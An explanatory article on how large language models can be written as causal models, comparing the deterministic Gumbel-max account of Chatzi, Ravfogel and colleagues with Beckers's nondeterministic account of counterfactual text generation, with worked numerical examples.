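# Language models as causal models: deterministic and nondeterministic representations of text generation

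## How a language model produces text, and what a counterfactual question about it asks

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT write their replies by drawing one of those pieces at random according to their probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Because the draws are random, the same prompt (the text a user supplies) can produce a different reply each time. This makes it hard to say what a model would have written on a past occasion if the prompt had been different. The original reply depended on both the prompt and the random draws, and it is not obvious whether to keep the same draws or make new ones when imagining a different prompt.

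Researchers usually answer "what if" questions of this kind with a causal model, a mathematical description of which things in a system depend on which others. They have proposed two ways of writing a language model as a causal model, which differ in how they represent the random draw.

### From prompt to output

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words, symbols or numbers. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, including one that marks the end of an output.

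Given the text so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Its last layer, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. Writing ℓ(t) for the logit of token t, the formula is

p(t) = exp(ℓ(t)/τ) / Σ exp(ℓ(s)/τ),

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The number τ is the temperature, which the user or developer can choose. Suppose a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and doubling it gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the token with the highest score, and "temperature 0" in practice means always taking that token.

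The sampler draws one token from the next-token distribution. Many samplers first discard the unlikely tokens, keeping either a fixed number of the most probable ones ("top-k" sampling) or the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total ("top-p" sampling). The system then appends the drawn token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network, which computes a new distribution. This loop runs until the sampler draws the end token or the text reaches a maximum length. Each draw therefore affects every later distribution. For example, once "blue" is in the text, "sea" becomes a more likely continuation.

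Every step in this loop except sampling is a fixed calculation. The network's parameters do not change during generation, so the same text yields the same next-token distribution. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) therefore attributes the whole disagreement to the sampling step.

Commercial services still give varying replies when users set the temperature to 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round intermediate results. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. Given exactly the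 same set of requests, the server computes exactly the same result. A causal model can therefore treat other users' requests as an input to the next-token distribution and hold them fixed along with the network's parameters, which doesn't affect how to represent the draw from that distribution.

At temperature 0, once such effects are set aside, the output is a function of the prompt. Everyone then agrees that running the model on another prompt shows what it would have written for that prompt. The disagreement begins at positive temperatures, which developers have a reason to use. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites several lines of evidence that forcing a model to choose its tokens deterministically makes its output worse.

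### Causal models

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for how each variable depends on its direct causes, which are called its parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is meat on the grill. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects turns the rules into a graph. In the models discussed here, the arrows never form a loop.

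An intervention sets a variable by replacing its rule and leaving all the other rules in place. Suppose the knob is on high and the meat comes out well done, and someone forces the flame to low by other means, such as kerosene and a match. In the model, the intervention replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = low". The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays high, because changes pass only in the direction of the arrows.

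The grill's equations leave nothing to chance. Most systems vary in ways that the listed variables do not explain, and a structural causal model accounts for this variation with noise variables. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, such a model has four parts: a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines; a set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside it; one function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Each function has the form

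v = f(pa, u),

where pa stands for the values of the variable's parents and u for the value of its noise. All the chance in the model sits in the noise. Anyone who knew every u could work out everything else with certainty.

In the causal graph of a language model, the prompt has no parents, and each generated token has the prompt and all earlier tokens as its parents. Both camps agree on this, but they disagree about whether each token has one more cause, a noise variable that determines which token the model generates.

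### Observing, intervening and looking back

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers. The first, association, covers what we can learn about one thing by seeing another. The second, intervention, covers what will happen if someone acts. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened on some occasion if things had been different, given what did happen.

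Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented disease to show how much the three can differ. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to it. Doctors mostly give a drug to patients with a certain symptom, which only resistant people develop. The drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else.

| Layer | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of those who took the drug survived? | 74% (against 32% of those who did not) |
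| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone had to take it? | 25% (against 40% if nobody took it) |
| Counterfactual | Of those who went without it and died, what share would have survived with it? | about 2% |

The drug looks beneficial in the first row only because doctors give it mainly to people who were likely to live anyway. The gap between the second and third rows matters more for language models. If everyone were made to take the drug, 25% would live. But nearly all the people who died without the drug lacked resistance, and it would almost never have helped them. When we answer a counterfactual question, we use their deaths as evidence about their resistance. No experiment can measure the 2% directly, because nobody can go back and treat people who have died. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate it because they wrote down the full set of equations, including the hidden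 resistance.

For a language model's prompts, the first two layers are equivalent. Nothing inside the model causes the prompt, so there is no counterpart to the doctors' habits, and the model behaves the same way whether it happens to receive a prompt or someone deliberately gives it that prompt. The interventional question (what would the model output if run anew on a different prompt?) still differs from the counterfactual one (what would it have output in the original run if the prompt had been different, given what it did output?).

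Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual has three steps. Abduction infers the noise from what happened. Action makes the change by replacing an equation, as in any intervention. Prediction recomputes the outcome with the inferred noise and the changed equation. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, shows what abduction contributes with a guessing game in which a player calls a fair coin and wins a dollar for a correct call. Either call wins half the time, so the two are equally good as interventions. But suppose the player called heads and won. The coin must have landed heads, so the player would certainly have lost by calling tails on that same toss.

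Evidence often rules out some values of the noise but leaves several possible, and then the answer to a counterfactual question is a probability. In another of Pearl's examples, a fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, and a separate fair coin decides whether each is present. Suppose there is no fire. Three equally likely combinations of the two coins remain, and only one includes oxygen, so the probability that striking a match would have started a fire is one third. If a single coin decides both, the absence of fire means that both are missing, and the probability is zero. In both versions, the answer to the interventional question, how likely a fire is if we strike a match, is one half.

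These calculations all assume that the hidden factors have the same values in the imagined case as in the actual one. Balke and Pearl (1994) build this assumption into their method in *Counterfactual Probabilities*. They consider two people, Ann and Bob, who both missed a party, and ask whether Bob would have come if Ann had. Bob's state that evening, such as being ill or angry with Ann, stays the same in the imagined case. This seems right for an illness, and for a coin that has already landed. It is much less clear whether a language model's sampler contains anything comparable that could stay the same under a different prompt.

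### What the model would have said that time

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an exchange in which a user asks a model for its favourite colour, and the model answers that it is blue, "the color of the sea". The counterfactual question is what the rest of the answer would have been if the model had picked purple.

The obvious approach, replacing "blue" with "purple" in the text and letting the model continue from there, does not isolate the effect of the word, because the model also makes fresh random draws. In the paper's illustration, the new continuation thanks the user for asking and asks for the user's own favourite. It no longer mentions the sea or anything else of the chosen colour. But running the model again from the original text with "blue" also produces a thank-you and a question, so the fresh draws alone were enough to change the subject.

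Chatzi and colleagues hold that a proper answer requires changing the text while the sampler behaves exactly as it did the first time. Existing systems can easily change the text, but the same sampler behaviour is not defined for the changed text, because a next-token distribution does not specify which token the sampler would have drawn from a different distribution. They add a rule that specifies this, and in their illustration the answer becomes that purple is "the color of lavender". The sentence keeps its structure, and only the content that depends on the colour changes. The exchange illustrates the idea but does not test it, and the lavender answer already assumes their view of the sampler.

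Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, make the same point about the sampler more generally. There are several ways to draw a token from a softmax distribution. As long as the probabilities are correct, the choice of method doesn't affect the answers to questions about association or intervention, but it does affect the answers to counterfactual questions. This is because two causal models can agree on the result of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened on a given occasion.

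Counterfactual questions about generated text have practical uses. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) examines how a piece of student writing would have read at a different score. The method infers noise that would have produced the original text, changes the target score in the prompt, and generates again with the same noise, so that the new version stays close to the original. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers language models that act as agents, carrying out actions in an environment based on a user's stated intent. It examines what the agent would have done, and what would have followed, if the user had worded the request differently.

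### A three-token example

A much smaller case is enough to compare the two representations numerically. Beckers takes it from work by Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti on sequential decision problems. In this case, a language model has only three tokens in its vocabulary, 0, 1 and 2, and it responds to one of two possible prompts with a single token.

| Token | Probability under the actual prompt | Probability under the alternative prompt |
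|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The model received the actual prompt and produced token 1. What is the probability that it would have produced token 2 if it had received the alternative prompt?

If the question is about a new run, the answer is in the last column, 0.6. The counterfactual reading adds the fact that the model produced token 1. Token 1 is impossible under the alternative prompt, so the whole probability has to go to tokens 0 and 2. Both are more likely under the alternative prompt than under the actual one, but the probability of token 2 doubles, while that of token 0 rises by a third. The representations differ in whether the appearance of token 1 on that occasion is evidence about how the probability would have been split between the other two tokens, so they give different probabilities for token 2.

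In the deterministic representation, each token is a function of the preceding text and a noise variable, and the noise keeps the same value in the imagined case. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. proposed this representation independently in 2024. Both used a version called the Gumbel-max model, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum.

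The nondeterministic representation assigns each token a probability given the preceding text and includes no noise variable to determine which token is drawn, so under a different prompt the tokens are sampled again. Beckers proposed it in 2025, applying the general theory from *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) to language models.

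## The deterministic position: each token as a function of the text so far and hidden noise

Chatzi and colleagues conclude that ordinary language models cannot, by design, answer counterfactual questions about their own output, because they are stateless, meaning they keep no record of the sampler's state when it picked each token. Holders of the deterministic position supply this missing state by describing the sampler as a function of the next-token distribution and some noise. The noise then has the same role as the already landed coin in Pearl's guessing game.

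### The structural equations

Chatzi and colleagues number the positions in an output from 1 up to a maximum length K. They write S₀ for the prompt and Sᵢ for the whole text up to and including position i. Three equations describe each step:

Dᵢ = network(Sᵢ₋₁)

Tᵢ = sampler(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ followed by Tᵢ

The network's architecture and parameters define the first function, which turns the text so far into the next-token distribution Dᵢ. The sampler takes Dᵢ and the noise Uᵢ and returns the token Tᵢ, which the third equation adds to the text. The noise values are independent of one another and of the prompt, and all have the same probability distribution. Once the end token appears, every later token is empty, so the text stops growing.

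The sampler function must reproduce the model's probabilities. If the next-token distribution gives a token a probability of 0.3, the chance of drawing a noise value that leads to that token must also be 0.3. Chatzi and colleagues cite a general proof that a suitable function and noise distribution always exist, so any language model can take this form without changing the probability of any text. Usually more than one function meets the requirement, so choosing one is an additional assumption.

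Now suppose the model has written a text using the noise values u₁, u₂ and so on, and we want to change the token at position i. The counterfactual text keeps the original tokens before that position and has the new token at it. From there on, each step is

Sⱼ = Sⱼ₋₁ followed by sampler(network(Sⱼ₋₁), uⱼ).

The network computes new distributions from the changed text, but each uⱼ is the value from the original run. A change to the prompt works the same way, with i = 0. Because the noise values are known, Pearl's abduction step is unnecessary, and the procedure returns a single text instead of a range of texts.

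In the exchange about favourite colours, the original reply had a full stop after "blue". When we change the colour to "purple", the sampler combines the new distribution with the same noise that produced the full stop. If a full stop is about as likely after either colour, it will probably appear again, and the next sentence will follow nearly the same text as before.

Each noise value is tied to a position in the output, regardless of which token appears there. If the changed text takes one more token to express something, the tokens that follow shift one position later, and each lines up with the noise value that originally helped pick the token after it. From then on, reusing the noise does little to keep the wording similar.

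### Recording the noise

The noise can be reused only if it was stored. The sampler that Chatzi and colleagues adopt needs a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an output of 1,000 tokens would require storing 100 million numbers.

Their algorithm avoids this by storing the state of the random number generator. Computers usually produce random numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from an internal state, and the same state always leads to the same numbers. In PyTorch, a widely used software library, the paper gives the size of this state as 16 integers, so the same output would need only 16,000. The algorithm works as follows:

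1. While the model writes the original text, record the generator's state at every position.
2. Copy the original text up to the change, and make the change.
3. At the next position, run the network on the changed text to get a next-token distribution.
4. Return the generator to the state recorded for that position, and produce the original noise again.
5. Apply the sampler function, add the resulting token to the text, and go back to step 3 until the end token appears.

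Recording a state of the generator for each position keeps the noise in its original place. Restarting the generator from the same seed, the number that sets its initial state, would shift the noise. In the colour example, everything up to "purple" is now part of the input, so a restarted generator would give the token after "purple" the noise that originally went to the first token of the reply.

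The method adds little computation and needs no further training of the model. But it works only for people who control the sampler and recorded its states when the text was first generated.

### The Gumbel-max model

The equations so far leave the sampler function open. Both Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues choose the Gumbel-max model. For each token v in the vocabulary, it draws a noise value G(v), independently of the others, and returns the token with the largest value of

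log p(v) + G(v).

The noise comes from the standard Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe the largest value in a big sample. The probability that a Gumbel value is below x is exp(−exp(−x)). To generate one, we can draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute −log(−log u). 90% of values lie between about −1.1 and 3.0.

The three-token example shows how this works. Suppose the noise values for tokens 0, 1 and 2 are 0.29, 1.61 and −0.30.

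| Token | Noise | Sum under the actual prompt | Sum under the alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | −0.91 | −0.63 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.69 | minus infinity |
| 2 | −0.30 | −1.50 | −0.81 |

Under the actual prompt, token 1 has the largest sum, which matches what the model produced. Under the alternative prompt, token 1 has a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its sum is minus infinity whatever its noise value. Token 0 then has the largest sum, so with these noise values the model would have produced token 0, even though token 2 is more probable under the alternative prompt. Some other noise values also lead to token 1 under the actual prompt but lead to token 2 under the alternative.

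We don't need to compute the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the log-probabilities differ from the logits by the same amount for every token, so adding the noise directly to the logits selects the same token. At other temperatures, we divide the logits by the temperature first.

### The same model as a race

The Gumbel-max model becomes easier to analyse when we rewrite it as a race. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, then E = −log u follows the exponential distribution with rate 1. This is the distribution of a waiting time that averages 1 and that has the same chance of ending in the next moment however long it has already lasted. The Gumbel noise is G = −log E, so

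log p(v) + G(v) = −log(E(v)/p(v)).

The largest sum therefore belongs to the token with the smallest value of E(v)/p(v). We can treat this value as the time token v takes to finish, with the first token to finish becoming the model's output. The time is exponentially distributed with rate p(v), so its mean is 1/p(v). A token with probability 0.4 takes 2.5 units on average, and one with probability 0.01 takes 100.

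It takes only a few lines to show that each token wins with the right probability. At time t, token v is still waiting with probability exp(−p(v)t). The probability density for v finishing at exactly time t, while every other token is still waiting, is

p(v) exp(−p(v)t) × Π exp(−p(w)t) = p(v) exp(−t),

where the product runs over all the other tokens w. The exponents combine into −t because the probabilities of all the tokens add up to 1. Adding up over all times gives p(v), as required. Ravfogel and colleagues give the equivalent proof with Gumbel densities.

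The result p(v) exp(−t) also shows that the winning time is exponential with rate 1 regardless of which token wins. Because exponential waits have no memory, the remaining wait for each losing token w when the race ends is exponential with rate p(w). These two facts are enough to derive the distribution of the noise given an observed token.

### Counterfactual stability

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) introduced the Gumbel-max model for counterfactual reasoning, though not for language. Programmers had long used the same trick to draw from a list of probabilities, without giving it a causal meaning. Oberst and Sontag chose it because it has a property they call counterfactual stability.

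Let p be the distribution from which the sampler drew token i, and let q be the distribution after some change. A structural causal model is counterfactually stable if, for every other token j,

q(i)/p(i) ≥ q(j)/p(j) implies that the counterfactual probability of j is 0.

Token j can replace token i only if the change multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's. If both tokens became less likely, j can still replace i as long as i's probability fell by a larger proportion. If no other token has a larger factor than i, the outcome is certain to be i again.

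Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens, A with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4, in which the sampler draws A. A change then raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3. Under a stable model, the sampler would certainly have drawn A again. If it had originally drawn B, it could switch to A, and we can calculate how likely that is. After the change, A must come up 70% of the time overall. The occasions on which the sampler originally drew A supply 60%, so the other 10% must come from the 40% on which it drew B, which means a quarter of those occasions switch. With two tokens, stability fully determines the answer, but with three or more it often allows several answers.

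The race form gives a short proof that the Gumbel-max model is stable. If token i originally beat token j, then E(i)/p(i) < E(j)/p(j), so E(i)/E(j) < p(i)/p(j). If j would beat i with the same noise after the probabilities change from p to q, then E(i)/E(j) > q(i)/q(j). Both inequalities can hold only if q(i)/q(j) < p(i)/p(j), or equivalently q(i)/p(i) < q(j)/p(j), which is the condition under which stability allows a switch. Oberst and Sontag prove stability by subtracting one inequality between Gumbel sums from the other, which cancels the noise. The guarantee applies when the sampler draws from the full next-token distribution, and Chatzi and colleagues note that top-k or top-p sampling can break it.

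Oberst and Sontag had noticed that a sampler with correct probabilities can still give odd counterfactuals. It can switch from one outcome to another whose probability has fallen, even though the probability of the original outcome has not changed. Stability rules this out. It also extends monotonicity, an assumption epidemiologists use for outcomes with two values, such as survival and death. Monotonicity means that a treatment that raises the survival rate never kills a patient who would have lived without it. Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity when there are two outcomes. Neither assumption can be tested, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

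Oberst and Sontag used stability to check medical decisions. They simulated the records of 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and trained a treatment policy on them. Standard methods rated the learned policy above the one that had produced the records, although it was worse. They then generated a counterfactual history for each patient under the learned policy. About a tenth of the patients had died but, according to the model, would have lived under the learned policy, which gave a reviewer a short list of cases to examine. In one of these cases, the learned policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood glucose was dangerously low. The model did not include glucose, so it predicted a quick recovery.

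A reviewer can learn from such a pair of histories only if the differences between them come from the treatment. Reusing the noise keeps the two histories identical until the treatments differ. Under stability, an outcome can then change only to one that the new treatment made more likely relative to the original outcome.

People who work with language models want stability for similar reasons. Chatzi and colleagues suggest an editing tool for users who like most of an output but want to change a few words while keeping the rest close to the original. Ravfogel and colleagues want pairs of sentences that differ only because of a change to the model, so they can see what else the change affected. Neither group treats stability as appropriate everywhere. Chatzi and colleagues cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal's argument that its use must be justified by knowledge of the particular application.

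The Gumbel-max model applies stability to tokens, which is a problem when the same token means different things in different texts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Gumbel-max model makes the observed token more likely in the imagined case than it would be in a new run. The exceptions are tokens that one of the two distributions makes certain or impossible. The paper imagines a text-based game in which a language model meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront the animal. The Gumbel-max model raises the probability of option 2, so evidence of caution makes a reckless choice more likely. The paper proposes carrying over the meaning of the action instead of the token. Its objection is strongest for numbered menus like this one, where the token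 has no meaning apart from the list. The objection is weaker for the editing tool, whose users want the same words to come back.

### Texts of any length, and changes to the model itself

Chatzi and colleagues set a maximum output length and change only the text that goes into the network. Ravfogel and colleagues remove both limits.

In theory, a language model assigns probabilities to texts of every length, so no finite list of variables covers all the tokens it might produce. The usual definition of a structural causal model allows only finitely many variables. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore define a well-founded structural equation model, which allows an infinite sequence of variables as long as every chain of causes, traced backwards, comes to an end. In a language model, the thousandth token depends on the 999 before it, the network's parameters and its own noise, and the chain stops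 at the first token. Once the noise is fixed, working forwards from there gives each token exactly one value. After the end token appears, the model sets that token's logit to infinity at every later position, so no other token can follow. Real systems all impose a maximum length, so this extension matters more in theory than in practice.

Changing the model's weights has more practical importance. Ravfogel and colleagues include the network's parameters among the variables of the causal model, so an intervention can replace them. We can then ask how a sentence would have read if an altered model had produced it. For example, they edit GPT2-XL so that it places the Louvre in Rome, and take sentences about the Louvre that the unedited model wrote. At each position, the counterfactual token is the one whose logit in the edited model plus its original noise is largest. Researchers often alter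 models this way to correct a fact or change a behaviour, and comparing the two versions of a sentence can reveal unwanted side effects.

### Inferring the noise behind an existing text

The recorded-state method doesn't work for a text if nobody recorded its noise. In that case, Ravfogel and colleagues use hindsight Gumbel sampling, which carries out Pearl's abduction step. It requires the text and the logits of the model that generated it. Below, a token's score means its logit plus its noise.

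1. Run the original model over the text, and note the logits at each position.
2. At each position, draw a score for the token that actually appears there. This score follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(ℓ(s)), where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary.
3. Draw a score for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit and cut off at the winning score, so that no other token can beat the one in the text.
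4. Subtract each token's logit from its score, which leaves its noise.
5. Generate a new text from the changed prompt or the changed model. At each position, add the inferred noise to the new logits and take the token with the largest sum. If the new text is longer than the original, draw fresh Gumbel noise for the extra positions.

Steps 2 and 3 can come in that order because the winning time in the race has the same distribution whichever token wins, so we can draw it first. The losing tokens had not finished by then, so for each one we add a further exponential wait to the winning time. Multiplying each token's total wait by its original probability recovers E(v), the noise in its exponential form.

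Each position can be treated separately, because the text determines the logits at every position and, once the logits are fixed, the noise at one position is independent of the noise at another.

Oberst and Sontag also describe a simpler method that draws noise at random and discards it unless it produces the observed outcome. This gives the same distribution as hindsight sampling, which gets usable noise values every time, but it wastes most of its draws when the outcome is unlikely. A token with a probability of 0.001 would take about a thousand attempts on average, and a long text contains many such tokens.

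Many different noise values could have produced the same text, and the procedure draws one set of them at random. Running it again gives different noise and perhaps a different counterfactual text, so the answer to a counterfactual question is a probability distribution over texts. With recorded generator states, the answer is a single text. In the deterministic position, there was only one text that the model would have written, and the answer is random only because we don't know the noise.

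### The three-token example worked through

In the example from the previous section, the actual prompt gives tokens 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model produced token 1. The alternative prompt gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. We want the probability that the model would have produced token 2 given the alternative prompt.

Let m be the time at which token 1 won, which is exponential with rate 1. Tokens 0 and 2, each with probability 0.3, had not finished by then, so their total waits were m + A and m + B, where A and B are independent exponential times with rate 0.3.

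To carry the noise over to the alternative prompt, we multiply each wait by the token's old probability and divide it by the new one. Token 0's wait becomes (0.3/0.4)(m + A), or 0.75(m + A). Token 2's becomes (0.3/0.6)(m + B), or 0.5(m + B). Token 1 now has a probability of zero and never finishes. Token 2 wins if

0.5(m + B) < 0.75(m + A), which simplifies to B < 0.5m + 1.5A.

It is easier to calculate the probability that token 2 loses. For given values of m and A, B exceeds 0.5m + 1.5A with probability exp(−0.3(0.5m + 1.5A)), which is exp(−0.15m) × exp(−0.45A). For an exponential time X with rate r, the average of exp(−cX) is r/(r + c). Averaging over m and A gives

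1/1.15 × 0.3/0.75 = 8/23.

Token 0 therefore has a counterfactual probability of 8/23 (about 0.35), and token 2 has 15/23 (about 0.65). Beckers reports the same values, rounded, for the Gumbel-max model.

Similar calculations give the answers for the occasions on which the model produces a different token under the actual prompt.

| Token produced under the actual prompt | How often this happens | Counterfactual probability of token 0 | Counterfactual probability of token 2 |
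|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 20/23 (0.87) | 3/23 (0.13) |
| 1 | 0.4 | 8/23 (0.35) | 15/23 (0.65) |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all occasions | | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last line matches the model's ordinary probabilities for the alternative prompt, as it must. Someone who knows only the prompt should give token 2 a probability of 0.6, and learning which token the model produced raises or lowers that probability. The row for token 2 follows from stability, because the change doubles token 2's probability, a larger factor than for either of the others. A model that produced token 2 would therefore have produced it again.

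Token 2's probability is 15/23, or about 0.65, rather than 0.6 because of m. Tokens 0 and 2 both lost the original race, so each must have waited at least m. Under the alternative prompt, this minimum shrinks to 0.75m for token 0 but to 0.5m for token 2, which gives token 2 a head start. Setting m to zero in the calculation gives token 2 a probability of exactly 0.6. Stability does not explain the difference, because token 1's probability falls to zero, so both of the other tokens have a larger factor and stability excludes neither.

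Beckers objects that this tilt towards token 2 "cannot be attributed to anything we learn from the actual observation". A defender of the Gumbel-max model can reply that we learn that tokens 0 and 2 both had noise low enough to lose. But this is informative only if each token has its own noise value and keeps it when the prompt changes. For someone who doubts that assumption, neither the observation nor stability is a reason to move from 0.6 to 0.65.

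### The argument from theories of choice

Ravfogel and colleagues draw on psychology to justify Gumbel noise. In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed that when a person compares several objects, each object produces an internal impression, which is the sum of a fixed score and random noise that varies from one occasion to the next. The person chooses the object with the strongest impression. Thurstone assumed that the noise followed a normal distribution, but he suggested trying other distributions too.

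In 1959, Duncan Luce instead placed a condition directly on the probabilities of people's choices. Under Luce's Choice Axiom, the odds of choosing one object over another do not depend on what else is available. Softmax probabilities satisfy this condition. If we remove some tokens from the vocabulary and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, the ratio between any two of them stays the same.

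Eric Holman and Anthony Marley later showed that Thurstone's model satisfies Luce's axiom if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which psychologists called the double exponential. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, found that only Gumbel noise reproduces the axiom when the experiment covers three objects and every pair among them, although other noise distributions give the same probabilities when people only choose between two objects.

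Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker condition. If someone can take one serving from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and is then offered ten identical servings of each but can still take only one, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models of Thurstone's kind, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. In the race form, the quickest of ten identical servings takes a tenth as long on average as a single serving, whichever the drink, so the odds do not change. With normal noise, the highest score among a drink's servings varies less as the number of servings grows, so the drink with the highest fixed score wins more often.

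Ravfogel and colleagues apply Yellott's theorem to language models. A softmax over three or more tokens determines the odds within every subset, so it corresponds to Yellott's complete experiment. Suppose a sampler adds independent, identically distributed noise to fixed scores and picks the token with the largest sum. If the result must always follow the softmax, the noise must be Gumbel, apart from a constant added to every value, which never changes the token picked. Once we accept a sampler of this kind and reuse its noise, every counterfactual question has a definite answer.

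The weak point is the assumption that the sampler uses separate noise for each token, which nothing in a language model requires. The network supplies scores, and any method of drawing from their softmax gives the right probabilities. Inverse transform sampling, for instance, uses one random number for the whole vocabulary, so it falls outside the class that Yellott's theorem covers. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other mechanisms exist, that some of them are also counterfactually stable, and that they can give different counterfactuals. They describe their use of Thurstone as mainly "an appeal to precedent", and add that the Gumbel-max model is simple and well understood.

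Thurstone could not inspect what happens in a person's mind when they compare two objects, so he postulated hidden impressions and tested whether they predicted people's choices. A language model's sampler is software, and its developers can read how it draws a token. Many samplers draw tokens with exactly the softmax probabilities, so matching those probabilities is no evidence that a particular sampler resembles Thurstone's model.

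Independent noise is also hard to justify for words. In the Gumbel-max model, the noise for "big" carries no information about the noise for "large". If the original text used "big" and the changed text makes that word impossible, the original choice of "big" does not favor its synonym "large" over any other token that was not chosen.

Chatzi and colleagues can avoid part of this objection because they build the Gumbel-max function into the sampler that writes the text, so the program does use separate noise for each token. When the text came from a system with another kind of sampler, hindsight Gumbel sampling infers the noise that a Gumbel-max sampler would have needed to produce that text, and only the precedent supports treating this noise as the cause of the original output.

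## The nondeterministic position: each token as a chance event

Beckers leaves out noise and treats each token draw as a chance event with no further cause in the model, so there is no need to justify a particular kind of noise. Answering a counterfactual question then requires a rule for what the actual draw reveals about draws that never took place. In this theory, it reveals nothing unless the imagined draw follows exactly the same text as the actual one.

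### Causal models without noise variables

In the version that Beckers uses for language models, a nondeterministic causal model has three parts: a set of variables, a graph of arrows with no loops, and a probability distribution over the variables. The distribution has to follow the graph, so that

P(all variables) = Π P(X | pa(X)),

where the product runs over every variable X, and pa(X) stands for the values of X's parents. A variable without parents is a root.

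In a nondeterministic model, each variable has a table of probabilities instead of a function, with one row for every combination of values its parents can have. Statisticians call such models causal Bayesian networks and have long used them to answer questions about association and intervention. To answer counterfactual questions, Pearl first converts the network into a structural causal model by adding hidden variables, whereas Beckers uses the tables directly.

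Beckers first formulated the theory without probabilities, letting an equation return a set of possible values instead of a single one. For a patient whose illness is certain to kill her if untreated, the equation for her recovery might return "recovers or dies" if she is treated and "dies" if she is not. Suppose she goes untreated and dies. A structural causal model must contain a noise value that settles whether treatment would have saved her. The nondeterministic model has no such value, so it remains possible both that she would have recovered with treatment and that she would have died anyway.

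The nondeterministic position is compatible with a deterministic world. Beckers claims only that, even if something in the world always determines the outcome, it may not be possible to represent it as a few variables with a stable function from their values to the result. Even where it is possible, we may have reasons to describe the system without those variables.

### What the actual run changes

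In Pearl's procedure, the noise carries information from the actual case to the imagined one. A model without noise needs another way to carry it, as an example from Galhotra and Halpern's *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) shows. A variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its only parent always has the same value. Suppose we observe that the variable is 1. A passage in Pearl's book on causality suggests using this evidence to update only the roots of the network and then recomputing everything else. The root's value was already certain, so the evidence doesn't change it, and the recomputed probability of a 1 is one half. It should be 1, because we observed a 1 and imagined no change. Galhotra and Halpern credit Beckers with finding the mistake.

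The remedy is an operation that Beckers calls the actualized refinement. For each variable, find the row of its table that matches the values its parents actually had. In that row, give probability 1 to the value the variable actually took. Leave all the other rows alone. If X took the value x when its parents had the values pa, the updated probabilities P′ are

P′(X = x | pa) = 1,

P′(X | pa\*) = P(X | pa\*) for every other combination pa\*.

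The next step is to intervene by replacing a variable's rule, as usual. The last step is to compute the probabilities of the imagined outcomes from the updated tables.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) explains why only one row should change. Before a run, each row describes what could happen if the parents took that row's values. The run starts from one combination of values and produces one result, so we learn what the mechanism did from that starting point and observe nothing about the others.

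The argument works only if the model is causally complete, meaning that once we know a variable's parents, no omitted factor still affects it. For example, a patient's general health might affect her chances both with and without treatment. If the model omits it, her death without treatment is evidence that she would have done badly with treatment too, and updating a single row ignores that evidence. Galhotra and Halpern, who independently developed an equivalent theory, also warn about hidden factors. Beckers counts computer programs, including language models, among the clearest examples of systems we can model completely, because people built them. The random number generator behind the sampler is the obvious candidate for an omitted cause, but Beckers regards it as an implementation detail that is not part of the intended interpretation of a language model.

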